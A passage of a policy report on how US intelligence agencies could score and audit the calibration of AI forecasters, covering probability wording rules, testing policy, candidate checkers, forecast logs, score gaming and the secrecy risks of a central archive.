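Friedman and colleagues tested this kind of rounding on 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project. Rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate, including when the researchers used the directive's bands. The result did not depend on extreme probabilities, short deadlines or a particular scoring rule. Rounding might have helped if the forecasters had been overconfident, because it would have made their most extreme answers less extreme. The forecasters were human, so the loss of accuracy for an AI forecaster could be larger or smaller.

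Vague words can also mislead decision-makers. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30%, but told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance". Kennedy took this to mean the odds were favourable.

British analysts use a similar scale, the Probability Yardstick, which has gaps between its bands. "Remote chance" stops at 5% and "highly unlikely" starts at 10%, so an analyst would have to round a model's 7% up or down before putting it into words. Like the American scale, the yardstick standardises wording but doesn't require anyone to check outcomes. The Canadian unit that Mandel and Barnes studied had a better system for scoring forecasts, because it kept the numbers in internal versions of its reports and gave officials the words. Directive 203 doesn't appear to prevent an American agency from doing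 the same.

### The rules on testing AI

The Biden White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (October 2024) contained the most detailed American rules. The strictest provisions applied to "high-impact" uses, such as AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision that could create significant risks to national security. Before using such a system, an agency had to test it in a realistic setting and show that it suited the task better than the alternatives. Where practicable, someone not directly involved in developing the system also had to evaluate it. Afterwards, the agency had to keep monitoring the system and train staff not to rely on it too much.

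The framework also barred agencies from distributing intelligence analysis based solely on AI output without warning readers, and it classed using AI as the only means of producing a finished intelligence report as high-impact. An AI forecaster that merely advised an analyst might not have been subject to the strict provisions. Agencies could also waive individual requirements for up to a year at a time. Even for high-impact systems, the framework left the choice of measures to the agency and did not mention calibration.

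None of the framework's provisions seems to be in force now. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinds Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 "and associated guidance". That phrase very probably covers the framework, which the new memorandum doesn't name, because the framework existed to carry out Biden's memorandum. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from a privacy advocacy group, objects that the new memorandum provides no comparable framework. Agencies may still be following internal rules they wrote to comply with Biden's memorandum, because the new one tells them to update their policies only after new guidance is out.

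The first part of that guidance, a policy on governing AI in national security systems, was due within 90 days, in early September. The second, standard methods for testing such systems, was due for review within 120 days, in early October. Neither appears to be public, but both may exist, since the memorandum also orders a classified annex and calls for publishing the test methods only "where appropriate".

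The memorandum requires testing in general terms and says that AI must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, under given conditions. That definition works for a radar, but a forecast that gives an event an 80% chance has not failed just because the event doesn't happen. Whoever writes the test methods would have to specify calibration for the reliability requirement to mean much for a forecaster.

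The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has its own rules for operational tests of AI, which are tests under realistic conditions of use. These rules, in *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), are probably still in force because the manual is based on the department's own directives, not on Biden's memorandum. But the manual explicitly excludes generative AI, which includes language models, until test procedures mature.

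The manual would be a poor guide to scoring forecasts in any case, because it defines accuracy as the percentage of correct predictions. Suppose two systems each predict 100 events, and 80 of each system's events happen. One gave every event a probability of 80%, and the other gave every event 99%. Both are 80% accurate by the manual's definition, but the first is perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.16, and the second is badly overconfident, with a score of about 0.20.

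Some of the manual's other requirements would suit an AI forecaster. Testers must keep an independent set of test data that the developer never sees, record changes to the model and its data, and detect when the data a system receives in use start to differ from earlier data. An agency could adopt these practices for a language model before the manual covers such models.

A companion guide, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), lists "calibrated trust" as something to test. The phrase normally means that users trust a system as much as its performance warrants, which the experiments on cadets and aircraft studied. Users who knew to ignore a forecaster with badly calibrated probabilities would still have well-calibrated trust in it.

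The Department of Defense's best-known AI policy, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), governs weapons, not analytic tools. Trump's memorandum ordered a rewrite of the policy by early September, but no new text seems to have appeared.

### Six possible checkers

No rule says who should check an agency's forecaster, so the agency would have to choose. The candidates differ in what they can see, whom they answer to and what they know how to do.

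| Checker | Access | Independence | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analytic unit | Full, on its own subject | Low | Knows the subject, may lack statistics |
| Internal evaluation office | Wide, if units cooperate | Moderate | Used to judging reports, less used to scoring forecasts |
| Inspector general | Wide | High | Strong in auditing |
| Legislative committee | Mostly summaries | High, though political | Few specialists |
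| Cleared outside institute | Whatever its contract allows | Moderate, since the government pays it | Strong in forecasting and statistics |
| Model's developer | Knows the model, rarely the outcomes | Low | Strong on the model |

These are rough judgments, and an office could be much better or worse than its row suggests. The unit that uses the forecaster is the hardest to leave out of the checking. Its analysts may be the only people who know that an obscure committee meeting settled a question, but they may also have argued for buying the system.

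An internal evaluation office would be the natural place for the scoring. ODNI already has evaluators who read reports from every agency and send results to Congress, so having them also score forecasts against outcomes would be a smaller step than creating a new body. But such an office would answer to the same leadership that has orders to adopt AI quickly. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, Vinh Nguyen, who was the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, writes that the new approach brings testing in-house and leaves accountability with commanders and agency heads. He urges Congress to fund independent evaluation.

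Inspectors general are better suited to checking whether the scoring is honest than to resolving hundreds of questions a year. If they resolved the questions themselves, somebody else would have to audit them. As auditors, they could take a sample of resolved forecasts and see whether they would have made the same rulings. The DoW Office of Inspector General's *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026) announced a review in June 2026, so defence auditors are already looking at AI.

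Congress can demand and fund calibration figures, but its committees have little time to produce their own. Its auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), can do more of the detailed work. However, an outside checker can find a problem without being able to make the agency fix it. When GAO made 13 recommendations on how the Defense Department tests weapons and other systems, the department fully accepted seven, partly accepted five and rejected one.

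Developers are becoming more important to the agencies. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) reports that in May eight AI companies agreed to deploy their systems on the Defense Department's classified networks. A developer can explain why a model's forecasts changed after an update, but it has a commercial interest in a good score. The developer should probably receive only totals for each type of question, because it could use individual outcomes to train its next model on the test.

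A sensible division of labour would leave the questions and the log with the analytic unit and have an internal office rule on outcomes without seeing the forecasts. An outside institute could design the scoring, an inspector general could audit a sample, and the committees could receive the totals. That would involve a lot of offices in checking one piece of software, and a small agency might manage with two people from another division, as the Canadians did, plus an occasional audit.

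### Proposals from outside and inside

The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* comes closest to a plan for this checking. It proposes that ODNI commission a new forecasting programme from a federally funded research centre, such as one run by MITRE or RAND. Officials would help to write the questions, see the forecasts in their regular briefings and request new ones. Reviews would assess how the forecasts influenced decisions and how those decisions turned out.

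The plan is for crowds of human forecasters, but the same centre could also put the questions to an AI forecaster, which would allow the direct comparison that the Canadian study lacked. The federation argues that IARPA's tournaments favoured questions that were easy to write and resolve over ones that were more relevant to policy. Involving officials should make the questions more useful, but it also makes the forecasts more likely to change the outcomes, and so harder to score.

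RAND's *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) makes a more modest proposal, that analysts add forecasting to the methods they already use, such as scenario planning and red teams, which argue an adversary's side. It emphasises structured questions and clear statements of uncertainty. Analysts might accept this more easily than a tournament. Well-structured questions are most of what an evaluator needs, but somebody also has to record the answers.

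In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, published in the CIA's journal in September 2026, Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, calls for investments and policy changes to transform intelligence work and warns that the intelligence community could otherwise become obsolete. In another article in the journal that month, Martin describes intelligence as a form of delegation, in which decision-makers rely on a service to observe and interpret what they cannot. If so, an analyst who relies on an AI forecaster is delegating part of the job again, and the decision-maker is even less likely to notice an error.

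### What the log must contain

Whoever does the checking will need records that the agency made at the time. A single entry, for a forecast of a missile test, might look like this:

| Record | Example | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact probability and time | 41%, at 09:00 on March 1 | Someone could pass off a later revision as the forecast |
| System version | Model release, prompts, search tools and settings | An old version's results could hide a new one's faults |
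| Inputs | The files the system read, with dates of receipt | Nobody could trace a planted report or rule out leakage |
| Resolution criteria | Any launch by March 31 counts, even if the missile explodes on the pad | The adjudicator could pick whichever reading suited the forecast |
| Readers and actions | The defence minister read it on March 2 and sent a ship | A successful warning would look like a false alarm |

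The agency has to fill in the first four rows before the outcome is known. It can fill in the last row any time up to the deadline, because an official may read the forecast weeks after the system made it.

Version numbers matter because combining forecasts from different versions of a system can hide the miscalibration of each. Suppose events to which the old version gave 80% happened 90% of the time, while those to which the new version gave 80% happened 70% of the time. With equal numbers of these forecasts from each version, the combined figure would be exactly 80%, and the agency would think its current system was perfectly calibrated when it was overconfident. Trump's memorandum may help, since it tells agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify a system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval.

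The log should include every run, including those that never reached a report. If an analyst asks the same question five times and saves only the answer closest to their own view, the log partly reflects the analyst's judgement. The log should also keep the questions that nobody could resolve, so that an auditor can draw a random sample of them.

Good records would not guarantee a useful evaluation. CNAS, a Washington think tank, warns (2025) that technical measures of an AI system may not correlate directly with its performance in operations. A forecaster could improve its Brier score on a thousand minor questions without helping with any important decision. The agency could at least check the record of readers and actions to see how often anyone used the forecasts.

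### Why agencies may not want a score

Resistance to numerical probabilities in intelligence analysis goes back decades. The Defense Intelligence Agency experimented with percentages in two of its main product lines in January 1976, but fifty years later the official scale still consists of words. The Federation of American Scientists blames internal politics for much of the failure to bring forecasting training and numerical probabilities into intelligence analysis.

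Some of the objections are about honesty. Mark Lowenthal, whose textbook Friedman and colleagues quote, asks what an official learns from a 70% forecast that they wouldn't learn from a 60% one, except that the analyst feels surer. That is a fair question about a single forecast. But if analysts record their numbers, anyone with a few hundred forecasts can check whether events given a 70% chance happen more often than those given 60%.

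A stronger objection is that people start to work for the score. A unit that wanted a low Brier score could ask its AI forecaster mostly easy questions, much as Hales feared that weather offices would stop warning thinly populated counties. Under Directive 203, analysts should not avoid difficult judgments, but a simple ranking by score would reward those who did. Comparing forecasters only on questions that all of them answered reduces the temptation to choose easy ones.

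Officials may dislike a log because it would show who read an 80% warning and did nothing. It would also show who bought a system that turned out to be worse than the analysts, at a time when the president has ordered agencies to adopt AI faster.

### The risk of keeping everything in one place

Agencies sometimes use secrecy as an excuse for not scoring their forecasts, but a central archive of forecasts would be dangerous if it leaked. An adversary would learn from the questions alone what the agency worries about and what it doesn't know. The forecasts would be more damaging because they could expose sources. If the probability of a secret arms deal jumped from 20% to 85% on a Tuesday, the adversary could ask who had learned of the deal by Monday, and might find the agency's source.

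Even published totals can give a secret away. Suppose an agency reports an average Brier score of 0.100 on 20 forecasts, and a month later reports 0.140 on 21. The new forecast's squared error must be

$$21 \times 0.140 - 20 \times 0.100 = 0.94$$

which means that the agency gave about 3% to something that happened, or about 97% to something that didn't. Anyone who knew what had happened that month could probably guess the question. Publishing once a year, in large batches, would make this much harder.

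Existing rules limit where the archive could be stored. *ISOO Notice 2026-01* (2026), from the Information Security Oversight Office at the National Archives, forbids staff to enter classified information into AI systems that are connected to the internet or to outside infrastructure, or that otherwise lack approval for it. An agency that wanted a language model to help resolve questions would therefore need to run it on an approved network rather than send the files to a developer's ordinary commercial service.

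Each unit could keep its own log instead of adding its entries to a single agency archive. It would send the central office only a digital fingerprint of each entry, a short code calculated from its text. If anyone later altered the entry, the code would no longer match. The fingerprint reveals nothing useful if the unit first adds a long random string to the entry. Without that string, someone who stole the fingerprint and guessed the wording of the question could discover the forecast by trying every probability from 0% to 100% until the code matched.

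Auditors would then visit the units and check a sample of entries against the fingerprints. This would protect sources better than a central archive, but it would slow the audits and make it harder to notice when the same planted report had caused forecasts in several units to go wrong.
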